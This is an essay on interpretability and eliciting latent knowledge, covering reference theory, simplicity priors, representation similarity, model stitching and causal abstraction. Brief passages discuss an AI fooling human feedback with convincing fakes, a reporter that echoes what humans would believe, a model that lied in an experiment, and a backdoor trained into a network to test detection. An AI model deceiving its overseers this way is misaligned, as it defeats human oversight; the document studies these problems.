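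One reader suggested that an AI that learns from human feedback while acting in the world would have to learn which things people's concepts refer to. The author replied that the feedback would still come from people who can be fooled. If they wanted a tree to stay standing, for example, the AI could cut it down and replace it with a papier-mâché one. Another reader thought that the ordinary concept, which a convincing fake would satisfy, might be good enough for an AI that isn't pushing very hard towards its goal. The author found this plausible and said the worry was mainly about AI far more capable than people.

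Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so people could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be so few, because a model might represent many people's beliefs. A long list could still be workable, since ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a thousand candidates, but the answers have to come from cases in which the candidates disagree. To distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, someone would need to know the right answer in a case that fools people.

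Jayabahu could label the cases in which the model lied, because the experiment set the secret bit. The vault's owner can label crude tampering but not tampering that nobody can detect. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes a method that might not need such labels, which checks whether the usual reason for a pattern in the observations also explains a new case.

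## Whether simplicity selects the intended concept

When two concepts fit the same data, we could choose the simpler one. People often choose between scientific theories this way, and a report of where the diamond is seems simpler than a report of what someone would believe about it. But this method works only if the intended concept is simpler than every rival that fits the data, and only if there is a good reason to use a measure of simplicity that ranks it first.

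### Lewis on eligible meanings

David Lewis used a version of this idea against Putnam's argument that we could rearrange what words refer to without changing which sentences are true. In *Putnam's Paradox*, he maintains that the world contains objective similarities and differences. A class whose members are objectively similar is more *eligible* to be what a word refers to than a miscellaneous class. He ranks silver things above metal things, metal things above green things, and green things above grue ones. (*Grue* is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word. A thing is grue if it is green before a certain date and blue from then on.)

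Lewis ranks properties by how easily they can be defined from the most basic ones, which he takes to be physical properties like mass and charge. Defining a cat in those terms would take a very long definition, but a random assortment of objects would take an even longer one. On his view, the correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between choosing high-ranking referents and making people's theories true. "Grue" can still mean grue because people use it that way.

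Putnam regarded any such proposal as just more theory, whose words he could reinterpret like any others. Lewis answered that the referents themselves have to be eligible. It isn't enough for sentences about eligibility to be true under some interpretation.

In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, J. R. G. Williams (2007) explains why this works against Putnam's rearrangements. Putnam takes the ordinary interpretation and adds a rule that swaps objects. If the ordinary definition of "cat" takes *n* symbols, the rearranged one written this way takes at least *n* + 1. But there might be a shorter way to write the rearranged definition, so Lewis has no guarantee that the ordinary one is simpler.

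Simplicity also doesn't determine which of two truly symmetric concepts is meant. The complex numbers *i* and −*i* can be swapped without changing any of the arithmetic, so neither is simpler. Lewis accepts that some uncertainty about reference remains. Quine had suggested that a word for rabbits might instead refer to undetached rabbit parts, and Lewis thinks those parts are hardly less eligible as referents than whole rabbits.

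### An interpretation made of numbers

Williams's own objection uses an interpretation that doesn't start from the ordinary one. He considers a version of Lewis's view in which the data are a community's platitudes, meaning the sentences too obvious to question, and an interpretation has to make them true. In 1949, Leon Henkin proved that every consistent theory in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", has an interpretation that makes all its sentences true. The things in the interpretation can be anything, as long as there are the right number of them.

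For example, suppose the only things are the numbers 0 and 1, and "dog" applies only to 0. Then the platitudes "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog" are both true. We can make all of a community's platitudes true in the same way if they are compatible with there being only *n* things, for some finite *n*. The things are the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, and each predicate applies to a list of these numbers, or to a list of pairs of them if it describes a relation.

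Williams then argues as follows:

1. The lists are finite, so the whole numerical interpretation has a definition of some fixed length *m*.
2. This interpretation makes the platitudes true whatever matter is ultimately made of.
3. Imagine a world that is just like ours down to the quarks, but where quarks consist of smaller particles. Only the smallest particles have the basic properties, so the definition of "human" becomes longer.
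4. By adding more layers of particles, we can make the ordinary interpretation as long as we like, while *m* stays the same.

Suppose the ordinary interpretation takes 1,000 symbols, the numerical one takes a million, and each new layer triples the length of the ordinary one. After seven layers, the ordinary interpretation takes about 2.2 million symbols and is no longer the simpler of the two.

Williams calls such worlds *Pythagorean*. Their inhabitants behave exactly as we do, but on this theory their word "dog" doesn't refer to dogs. Williams claims only that the numerical interpretation would be simpler than any sensible one, not that it would be the simplest of all. He adds that our own world might be Pythagorean, because both definitions are enormous and nobody knows which is longer.

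### Replies to Williams

Williams discusses one possible solution, which is to count some large-scale properties as basic. If being human were basic, extra layers of particles wouldn't lengthen its definition. But he thinks this is an extravagant metaphysical claim to make just to rescue a theory of meaning. He would prefer some other objective way to distinguish interesting large-scale properties from arbitrary ones, but doesn't propose one.

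Drobňák (2021), in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, objects that Williams compares the lengths of interpretations in different units. For example, the numerical interpretation might take 2,000 connectives (words like "and" and "or") in basic mathematical terms, while the ordinary one takes 2,500 in basic physical terms. Drobňák likens comparing these counts to judging a high jump by measuring one athlete in centimetres and the other in inches, with no known rule for converting between the units.

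He therefore requires both definitions to use the same basic terms. If those terms are physical, we have to define each number by its role in a theory that also mentions physical things, and then define those things too. This would probably make the numerical interpretation longer than the ordinary one.

This is a serious objection because Williams assumes in a footnote that mathematical terms are basic, or at least that their definitions are the same length in every world. But Drobňák doesn't estimate either length, and his conclusion depends on allowing only basic terms from physics.

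Lewis may not have held the view that Williams criticises. Williams leaves open whether the objection applies to the theory Lewis preferred, in which conventions link sentences to the beliefs people use them to express. *Lewis on magnetism* rejects a reading of Lewis in which naturalness only breaks ties between theories of word meaning that agree about whole sentences. It argues that this role is unmotivated, since word meanings could just as well be whatever linguists find easiest to work with.

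### Penalising complex translators

In the diamond-in-the-vault example, the direct translator reports what the predictor has inferred, while the human simulator reports what a person would believe. One proposal for selecting the direct translator is to penalise complexity. For instance, designers could add a reporter's length in bits to the number of bits needed to correct its wrong answers in training, and choose the reporter with the lowest total.

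This does exclude some bad reporters. A reporter could answer 10,000 yes-or-no training questions from a memorised table of 10,000 bits. The table's length, like that of Williams's lists, doesn't depend on how the predictor represents the world. If an honest translation takes 12,000 bits, the table is shorter. With 20,000 questions, the table needs up to 20,000 bits, so the honest translation is shorter.

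Extra questions don't help rule out the human simulator, because it can answer all of them without getting longer. If people's answers contain mistakes, extra questions make the problem worse. Suppose 1 per cent of the training answers are wrong and the human simulator repeats every mistake. Correcting the direct translator's answers to match the training answers takes about 0.081 bits per question, or roughly 800 bits for 10,000 questions. Simplicity then selects the direct translator only if it is more than about 800 bits shorter than the human simulator before these corrections. With 100,000 questions, the difference would have to be more than about 8,000 bits.

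### How short is an honest translation?

Collin Burns, whose team developed contrast-consistent search, has argued that the direct translator, which translates honestly, has a short description, according to Leo Gao's *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*. A list of correct answers to questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers) is true, would describe the direct translator if the list were long enough to identify it. We don't have to know the answers, because the argument only concerns how long the description would be.

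A program can fill in the details by trying every possible reporter and stopping at the first one that gives all the listed answers. If each answer excludes half of the remaining candidates, 100 answers can pick out one reporter from about $10^{30}$. The description must also include the questions and the search program, but it could still be fairly short.

However, the same method also gives a short description of the human simulator if we replace the correct answers with the ones a person would give. Burns's argument therefore limits how long the honest translation can be, but doesn't show that it is shorter than the human simulator.

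Gao also doubts that a short description would help in practice, because such a description can require an enormous amount of computation. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, and one more line can specify perfect play, but nobody has built a neural network that is known to play perfectly. Gao accepts that the direct translator may be short as a program but thinks it could be very complicated as a neural network. If so, a penalty on network size could count heavily against it.

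Gao compares the direct translator to a person in a room with a computer that simulates every molecule of a scene. Understanding that we want to know what is really there doesn't help this person much, because they still have to work it out from the molecules.

A predictor that has learned to forecast what people do may already contain a model of how they judge what they see, which could make the human simulator simpler. The reporter would only have to find that model and read off its answer. Gao doesn't say outright that this would be shorter than an honest translation, and which is shorter probably depends on the predictor. If the predictor tracks objects in space but has no model of people, a human simulator would have to include a whole model of human judgement, so the honest reporter would probably be shorter. If the predictor has a good model of people but its other variables are unlike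 any human concept, the human simulator would probably be shorter.

Gao suggests that if the predictor's concepts are easy to translate into human ones, sufficiently good supervision might make an honest translation the simpler option. But the system may never learn to translate honestly if no training case requires it.

### Simple in which language?

The comparisons so far assume that each concept has a definite length. Goodman's example shows that its length depends on which words we treat as basic. Suppose the date in the definition of "grue" is 1 January 2050, and let *bleen* mean blue before that date and green from then on. English speakers can define the new words:

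- Grue: green before 2050, blue from then on.
- Bleen: blue before 2050, green from then on.

But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words could define ours in exactly the same way:

- Green: grue before 2050, bleen from then on.
- Blue: bleen before 2050, grue from then on.

If a basic word takes 5 bits and a definition of this kind takes 40, the lengths are as follows.

| Basic words | Length of "green" | Length of "grue" |
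|---|---:|---:|
| Green and blue | 5 bits | 40 bits |
| Grue and bleen | 40 bits | 5 bits |

Green is 35 bits simpler than grue in one language and 35 bits more complex in the other. Observing emeralds before 2050 can't settle which concept someone means, because every green emerald is also grue until then.

*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams, 2011) describes a more extreme example from Lewis. For any physical theory, however complicated, we can invent a word *F* that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing if it is false. The short sentence "something is *F*" is then equivalent to the whole theory. Lewis avoids this by requiring people to state theories in a standard language, whose predicates stand only for basic properties. So we can't use the length of a definition to find out which properties are basic, because we need to know which ones are basic before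 we can measure the length.

### The invariance theorem

A theorem about computer programs limits how much the choice of language can matter. Let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program in the programming language $U$ that outputs $x$, and let $V$ be another language. Both have to be *universal*, meaning that each can express any computation. The *invariance theorem* states that there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that, for every $x$,

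$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c_{UV}.$$

The proof uses an interpreter for $V$ written in $U$. Attaching it to the shortest $V$ program for $x$ gives a $U$ program for $x$. The extra length is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every $x$. An interpreter for $U$ written in $V$ gives a second constant, $c_{VU}$.

If $x$ takes a million bits and the interpreter takes 8,000 (one kilobyte), the choice of language makes a difference of less than 1 per cent. That is why people often ignore the constant. But for a choice between two concepts, $a$ and $b$, we need the difference between their lengths. Applying the theorem once in each direction gives

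$$K_V(b)-K_V(a)\;\ge\;K_U(b)-K_U(a)-(c_{UV}+c_{VU}).$$

If each of the two interpreters is 8,000 bits long, the theorem guarantees that $a$ is shorter than $b$ in one language only if it is more than 16,000 bits shorter in the other. A smaller difference may be reversed when the language changes, as it is for green and grue.

More data can often make up for a poor choice of language. Suppose the language describes a bad hypothesis in 16,000 fewer bits than a better one, but the better one saves 0.531 bits per observation, as the camera's log did for the coin tosses. After about 30,000 observations, the better hypothesis has the lower total. But if both concepts fit every observation equally well, neither saves bits relative to the other, and no amount of data will offset the initial difference. The constant therefore matters most when simplicity is supposed to decide between the candidates.

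Some of those choices depend on very few bits. In a predictor with a million variables, we can identify any one of them with a 20-bit number. If the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading were each one of those variables, their descriptions would be equally long. A code that gave shorter numbers to frequently used variables might make one description shorter, but not necessarily the temperature's. Algorithmic condensation also measures information by program length, so its comparisons depend on the choice of language in the same way.

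We have good reason to ignore grue, since no sensible language treats it as basic, but that doesn't help much with the concepts that are most likely to cause trouble. "Hot" and "reads hot" are both ordinary concepts, as are "a diamond" and "something that looks like a diamond". A reasonable language could give either member of each pair the slightly shorter description.

### Building in the intended structure

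Programmers could try to build the intended meaning into a model instead of relying on simplicity to select it. The quantum chemistry thought experiment, in which the search produced a computer made of simulated atoms, suggests how this approach could fail. Preferring simple starting states might even make that outcome more likely, because a computer with a compact program could take fewer bits to describe than the position of every atom on a planet.

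Something similar happens with real networks. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced a network with memory cells for storing information over time. They warned that early in training, the network would tend to use those cells for other purposes, such as adding a constant to its calculations. Later, researchers at Anthropic changed how a language model's neurons compute their outputs, hoping that each neuron would stand for one concept. This didn't solve the problem, and they turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

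Building structure into a network can work when no choice of weights can bypass it. For example, a *convolutional* layer applies the same small filter at every position in a picture, so when a pattern moves, the layer's response to it moves too, whatever the weights are. But it is much less clear what restriction would force a variable to stand for a diamond.

The thought experiment shows that giving a structure an intended meaning isn't enough to make an optimiser use it that way, but not that the intended use is always rare. That claim is a prediction about which solutions a search would find, and a more limited structure or a different search might make the intended use more common.

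One reply is that programmers can let the model represent anything, then impose structure on how they divide it up. A concept of a strawberry should still be usable after a machine learns quantum field theory, so we could look for information that many likely hypotheses about the world have in common. This would narrow the search, although the person who suggested it concedes that it wouldn't solve the whole problem.

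The method should exclude the quirks of any single program, but it may not distinguish a strawberry from a convincing plastic one. All surviving hypotheses have to predict what the webcam will show, so they share information about how the strawberry looks, but perhaps only some also represent what it is made of.

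## Matching representations that do different work in a network

A network can represent the intended concept without using it. Suppose a machine sent to fetch a strawberry has one internal variable for whether an object is a real strawberry and another for whether it looks like one. If only the variable for appearance affects what the machine picks up, it may come back with a plastic strawberry, even though anyone who inspects its internal model will find the right concept.

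Two representations can carry the same information and have the same relational structure but play different causal roles in a network. To direct a system, people therefore need to know what role a representation plays.

### Similar representations and similar outputs

*Representational similarity* is how alike the patterns of activity inside two networks are. *Functional similarity* is how alike their outputs are given the same inputs.

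Centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the scores in the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, measures representational similarity. To calculate its simplest version, feed the same inputs to both networks and record the activity of a hidden layer, one between input and output, as a list of numbers $h_i$ for each input. Subtract the average over all inputs, then multiply each pair of lists together number by number and add up the results, which gives a table $K_{ij}=h_i\cdot h_j$. If $L$ is the same table for the other network, then

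$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional, and 0 if nothing in one layer correlates with anything in the other.

A small example shows how far this can diverge from functional similarity. Suppose rooms are warm ($t=1$) or cold ($t=-1$), and bright ($l=1$) or dark ($l=-1$), with all four combinations equally common. Three linear networks receive both facts about a room:

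- Network A has one hidden neuron, whose activity is $t$, and outputs that activity.
- Network B has the same neuron plus another, whose activity is $10l$. It also outputs $t$, because the weight from the brightness neuron to the output is zero.
- Network C has the same hidden layer as B, but outputs a tenth of the brightness neuron's activity, which is $l$.

| Networks compared | CKA of hidden layers | Outputs |
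|---|---:|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | Identical |
| B and C | 1 | Unrelated |

In A's hidden layer, a warm bright room and a warm dark room have the same representation. In B's, they are 20 units apart, while a warm room and an equally bright cold room are 2 units apart.

A general rule lies behind the first row. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W_1$ to get the hidden activity, and multiplies that by $W_2$ to get the output. For any invertible $Q$,

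$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x=W_2W_1x.$$

We can therefore transform the hidden layer by $Q$ and undo the change in the outgoing weights. A rotation preserves the similarities within the layer, but a $Q$ that stretches some directions more than others changes them.

### How much freedom a hidden layer has

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every set of weights that lets a two-layer linear network fit its training data as well as possible. In one example, a network links items to their positions in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. The network still performed the task, but the similarities in its hidden layer no longer reflected the hierarchy.

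They then let the weights drift randomly among the solutions. The outputs stayed the same, but a linear decoder trained on the original hidden activity soon stopped working. So a probe that reads a concept correctly could fail after further training, even if the network's behaviour doesn't change.

Researchers also compare networks by how well a linear formula predicts one network's hidden activity from another's. When Braun and colleagues did this, how accurate the predictions were depended only slightly, on average, on whether the two networks computed the same function. It depended most on how much information irrelevant to the task each network carried. In the room example, B's hidden layer predicts A's perfectly, but A's can't predict the brightness neuron in B.

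Much of this freedom disappears if the network has to work despite small random errors in its weights. These errors do the least damage when the hidden activity and the output weights are both small, and those solutions all have the same table of similarities. Suppose each output weight in the room example is off by a random amount with variance $s^2$. Network A's expected squared error is $s^2$, but B's is $s^2+100s^2=101s^2$, because an error in B's zero weight adds some of the strong brightness signal to the output.

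Neither noise in the inputs nor a requirement to perform well on new data narrows the representations in this way. Braun and colleagues therefore suggest that networks may have similar representations because training favours small weights. This preference could explain some of the agreement between trained models, but they call it a bias of training rather than a general principle.

Nonlinear networks can also give the same answers with different hidden activity. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 pictures, taken together, looked like an image of two elephants. The network gave every training picture the same label as before. This took deliberate effort, though, whereas ordinary training from small weights had produced a hidden layer that reflected the digit classes.

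### Joining two networks together

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers cut two trained networks and connect the first part of one, the *sender*, to the last part of the other, the *receiver*. They join the parts with a *stitch*, a small and usually linear layer, and train only the stitch. If the combined network is at least as accurate as the original receiver, they call the two networks compatible at the layer where they were cut. Many researchers have taken compatibility as evidence that two networks capture similar information.

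Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, constructed cases where this inference fails. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so a network could classify the pictures by either shape or colour. They trained some networks on versions where only shape predicted the label, and others on versions where only colour did. Every sender they tried was compatible with a receiver trained on shape, at all five layers they tested. The combined networks were more accurate than the receiver alone.

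A network trained on colour might still pass on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a sender on plain coloured images and stitched it to a receiver trained on grey digits. The receiver was 99 per cent accurate on its own digits, and the combined network was 100 per cent accurate on the plain colours, whichever layer the two were joined at. They then replaced the sender with ten clusters of random numbers, one for each class. These were also fully compatible with the receiver.

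The stitch succeeds because it only has to move each cluster to the place that the receiver maps to the corresponding digit. The labels in its training data determine which cluster goes where, so it doesn't matter what the clusters originally represented.

The tests with plain colours and random clusters depart from normal practice because the stitch learns a task the receiver was never trained on. Smith and colleagues did this deliberately, to rule out leaked information. But the test with coloured digits followed the usual procedure, and it couldn't distinguish colour from shape either. A failed stitch isn't conclusive, because training may have missed a good transformation.

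Representational similarity does place some limits on stitching. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses *kernel alignment*, a measure closely related to CKA, to bound the error after stitching. It also proposes stitching from an untrained network to see how much the stitch can learn by itself. Neither overturns Smith and colleagues' conclusion, since the error can still be low when the sender's information is quite different.

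A stricter version of the test checks whether both networks ignore the same features of an input. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) start from random noise and search for an input that produces almost the same activity in the sender as an ordinary picture does. If the sender detects only colour, the result might have the same background as the picture but a meaningless smudge in place of the digit. They train the stitch on these inputs, using the receiver's responses to them as the target, and test it on ordinary pictures. A receiver that relies on shape responds to the smudge, so the stitch learns the wrong correspondence and the test reveals the difference.

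Athanasiadis and colleagues report that this reduces the problem Smith and colleagues found. Their results also suggest that networks trained to resist small malicious changes to a picture are less like ordinary networks than earlier stitching experiments had implied. The method doesn't work if the stitch is trained only on the correct labels, because the receiver's response to the smudge then plays no part. Since nobody has an independent measure of how similar two networks are, they have to judge the test partly by whether its results seem sensible.

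### Features that detect and features that steer

The activity of Network B's brightness neuron shows exactly whether the room is bright, but changing that activity has no effect on the network's output. Braun and colleagues added neurons of this kind to their digit network to change its internal similarities without changing its function.

A feature can also steer the output without detecting anything. Suppose we give B another neuron whose activity is 0 for every room, and add five times its activity to the output. This neuron carries no information about the room, but setting it to 1 by hand raises the output by 5. Someone who found it through this kind of experiment might take it for the network's representation of temperature. Braun and colleagues' equations allow this, because the output weights can take any value along directions of the hidden layer that no training input reaches.

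This distinction matters for sparse autoencoders, which learn features by reconstructing a network's activity. If an autoencoder could use only one feature to describe B's original hidden layer, brightness would give the best reconstruction, because it accounts for 99 per cent of the variance there. The feature would detect brightness well, but it would be useless for changing the output. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, that a set of features can reproduce a network's activity almost perfectly through approximate shortcuts that differ from the network's own computation.

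To identify a feature as a network's working concept of temperature, we need evidence that it varies with temperature on ordinary inputs and that this variation affects the output. If the output changes when we force the feature to an unusual value, that is weak evidence, because the unusual value may activate a *dormant pathway*, a route to the output that ordinary inputs don't use.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about one method for locating concepts. Critics objected that the method could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a network works. Its defenders replied that it still let people predict and control the network. Both sides have a point, since the extra neuron in B works well as a control for the output but doesn't represent temperature.

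### Matching a network to any algorithm

Researchers can avoid many unusual values by replacing some of a network's activity with its activity on another input, which is called an *interchange intervention*. For example, a network might receive two pairs of objects and have to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this checks each pair and compares the results. To test whether the network uses it, researchers give the network an input in which only the left pair matches, so the correct answer is "no". They then replace the activity thought to represent the left pair's result with the corresponding activity from an input whose left pair doesn't match. If the network uses the algorithm, its answer should change to "yes". The network's score is the proportion of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

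*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind these tests, partly to guard against plausible explanations unrelated to a network's internal workings. A single variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map* to convert a layer's activity into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back. They usually require the map to be linear.

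If alignment maps can be arbitrarily complicated, the test loses its meaning. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a perfect match then exists between any network that performs a task and any algorithm for that task, under these further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activity.
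- At every layer, some pattern of activity produces each possible output.
- The order of the network's computations leaves room for the algorithm's steps.

In outline, the match is possible because the activity in a layer identifies the input. An unrestricted map can use that activity to find the value of every variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can convert the new combination of values into activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to produce different activity for different inputs and turn the final activity into an answer.

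The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. On the task with two pairs, linear maps matched the algorithm less well at the third layer of a small trained network, which suggested that the intermediate results were harder to find there. This difference disappeared with flexible maps. An untrained network with random weights scored over 80 per cent with the most flexible map.

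They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences like "Ann and Ben were in the shop, and Ben gave a book to". The next word should be "Ann", which the algorithm determines from the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, untrained models scored 100 per cent, although they couldn't perform the task. The largest model tested began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave it a nearly perfect score throughout. With linear maps, the scores rose roughly as the model's ability improved.

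As with Newman's objection, a match that is guaranteed is no evidence, so the test must restrict which maps it allows. Allowing only linear maps makes the claim somewhat informative again, because they often fail to produce a match, as they did with the untrained language models.

Testing a map on different material can also show that it doesn't generalise. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, the flexible map scored poorly. It had worked on new sentences containing familiar names, so it had learned more than the training sentences, but it didn't capture a general variable for the order of the names.

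These remedies don't settle which maps to allow. Some concepts may be represented nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss them. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour the linear results for Pythia, but say they can't formally justify this. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

### Many explanations of one small network

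Even without flexible maps, a network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute xor, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build xor from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first is 1" and "only the second is 1", then combine the answers.

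One of their networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for a computer to search very thoroughly. They looked for explanations from both ends:

- Starting with the network, they looked for *circuits*, parts that still compute xor when everything else is removed. They found 85. Each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical steps, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in all.
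- Starting with two possible algorithms, they looked for groups of neurons that responded correctly to every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit-based explanation. Training on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more tasks made no clear difference.

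A circuit that works after we delete the rest of the network may not be the part that the complete network relies on, so these counts don't mean that the network uses thousands of algorithms at once. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for the whole network and justify anything it leaves out. They doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, since it would be odd to dismiss a completely different one just because it uses one more neuron.

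Researchers don't know how far the problem extends to large language models, where nobody can list all the circuits. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few small layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

Perhaps an explanation doesn't have to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, they may not need to know whether another would do as well. But someone who wants to change a single concept has to choose which neurons to alter. Two explanations can pass all the same tests, yet locate the concept in different neurons and give different predictions for a change that the tests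 didn't include.

### When two networks count as the same

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study when two models share an interpretation, meaning a short algorithm that explains how they make their decisions. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for this, based on the similarity of the models' representations, and a method for estimating whether two models share an interpretation.

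Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare the functions that networks compute. The usual way is to compare outputs on a sample of inputs, but this can miss differences that appear only on other inputs. Comparing the weights directly can make networks that compute the same function look different, because renumbering a network's neurons rearranges its weights without changing what it computes.

Their method, *tensor similarity*, avoids both problems for networks that multiply signals together instead of using the standard nonlinear functions. Each output of such a network is a polynomial in the inputs, such as $3x_1^2+2x_1x_2$. Many different sets of weights can produce the same polynomial, but once we combine equivalent terms like $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$, the coefficients identify the function. If $f$ and $g$ are the functions that two networks compute, their similarity is

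$$\frac{\mathbb E[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\|f(x)\|^2\;\mathbb E\|g(x)\|^2}},$$

where the average is over independent, normally distributed inputs. We can calculate this from the weights, without running either network on any data. The score is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. For the networks in the room example, it is 1 for A and B and 0 for B and C.

To test the method, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers, then added a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a trigger, by teaching it to classify any picture with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. The backdoor worked 96 per cent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test pictures remained at 81 per cent. The researchers saved versions of the network before and after the change. For each measure, the table shows the average similarity between versions on the same side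 of the change, minus the average between versions on opposite sides. A larger number means the measure reveals the backdoor more clearly.

| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---:|
| Outputs on ordinary pictures | 0.09 |
| Weights, directly | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on pictures with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on marked pictures gives the clearest result, but it requires already knowing the trigger. Similarly, according to the post that introduces *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, selecting the output for 9 in advance would be cheating, though tracing the difference back through the weights would mostly lead to that output anyway.

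The method doesn't apply to most leading models, which use other nonlinear functions. It is also more reliable for detecting that something has changed than for identifying what changed. One reader of the post pointed out that in a language model, much of the measured difference might come from behaviour on random strings that nobody would type. An author replied that this was an advantage, and that the formula could give more weight to the kinds of input someone cares about. But choosing those inputs makes the method partly dependent on data again, which it was meant to avoid.

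The post also recommends tensor similarity for work on natural abstractions and condensation, because it can establish whether two functions are equivalent on all inputs. It could help check a proposed translation if both sides are networks of the right kind and take the same inputs. It wouldn't apply to Alice and Bob, because her inputs are photographs and his are infrared images. A perfect score also wouldn't show that two networks contain the same concepts, since networks A and B score perfectly even though only B has a neuron for brightness.

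## Evidence that can narrow the choice

When several candidates for a concept fit the evidence equally well, more evidence of the same kind won't narrow the choice. People need cases where the candidates give different results. They could supply some correct matches in advance, change one variable and see what else changes, look for the reason behind a correlation, or check whether a concept still works after the model has learned more.

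### Anchors

An *anchor* is a pair of items, one from each system, that are known to correspond, such as a picture and its caption. Anchors rule out every match that contradicts them, so the only symmetries left are those that keep all the anchored items in place. In the compass square, knowing which of Bob's items are north and east leaves only one match, but knowing which are north and south leaves two, because east and west can still trade places.

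Spaces with more dimensions need more anchors. If two 300-dimensional spaces differ only by a rotation or reflection, determining the match from anchors alone takes 300 anchors in independent directions.

Kordes and Dorent (2026), in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, matched a vision model to a language model with 500 captioned photographs as anchors. They also used thousands of other pictures and texts with no known matches. Their method works as follows:

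1. Describe each picture by its similarities to the 500 anchor pictures, and each text by its similarities to the 500 anchor captions. A picture of a fox may resemble the anchor picture of a dog more than that of an aeroplane, and a text about a fox should have much the same profile.
2. Match all the pictures to all the texts at once, giving every item the same total share. Choosing the nearest text for each picture separately works less well, because a few texts are the nearest to many different pictures.
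3. Train two small networks to reproduce these matches, so that they can also place new pictures and texts in a common space.

They compared this with several other methods, including SUE, which relies mainly on the similarities within each space, and SOTAlign, which starts from a simple linear match between the known pairs. The table shows how often each method ranked the right text first, given 500 known pairs. The photograph tests had 400 texts to choose from, so random guessing would be right 0.25 per cent of the time.

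| Method | Flickr30k photographs | MS-COCO photographs | Molecules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training on the known pairs alone | 22.1% | 14.6% | 16.1% |
| SUE | 7.8% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| SOTAlign | 35.6% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| Kordes and Dorent | 36.6% | 29.1% | 22.1% |

Methods that used no pairs did little better than guessing on the same models. Adding a Gromov–Wasserstein term, which compares the distances within each space, never improved Kordes and Dorent's matches. The unmatched pictures and texts did help, just as much when none of the texts described any of the pictures.

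Broad categories were much easier than individual captions. The networks trained on Flickr30k correctly sorted 90 per cent of a separate set of pictures into seven classes, such as cat, dog and mountain.

Harder tests need more pairs. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) took its pairs from one collection of pictures and tested the match on another. With 100 pairs the method failed. With 10,000 pairs and up to a million unmatched items of each kind, it ranked the right item first about 30 per cent of the time, and it needed only about a quarter as many pairs as a standard method to do equally well. The results were much better for models that already placed the same items close together, so anchors supplement shared structure rather than replace it.

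Accuracy also depends on where the pairs come from. When Roschmann and colleagues took their 10,000 pairs from MS-COCO instead of a broader web collection, the method found the right MS-COCO picture for a text 34.8 per cent of the time, up from 26.5 per cent. But its accuracy at naming objects in a different collection, ImageNet, fell from 46.1 to 35.8 per cent.

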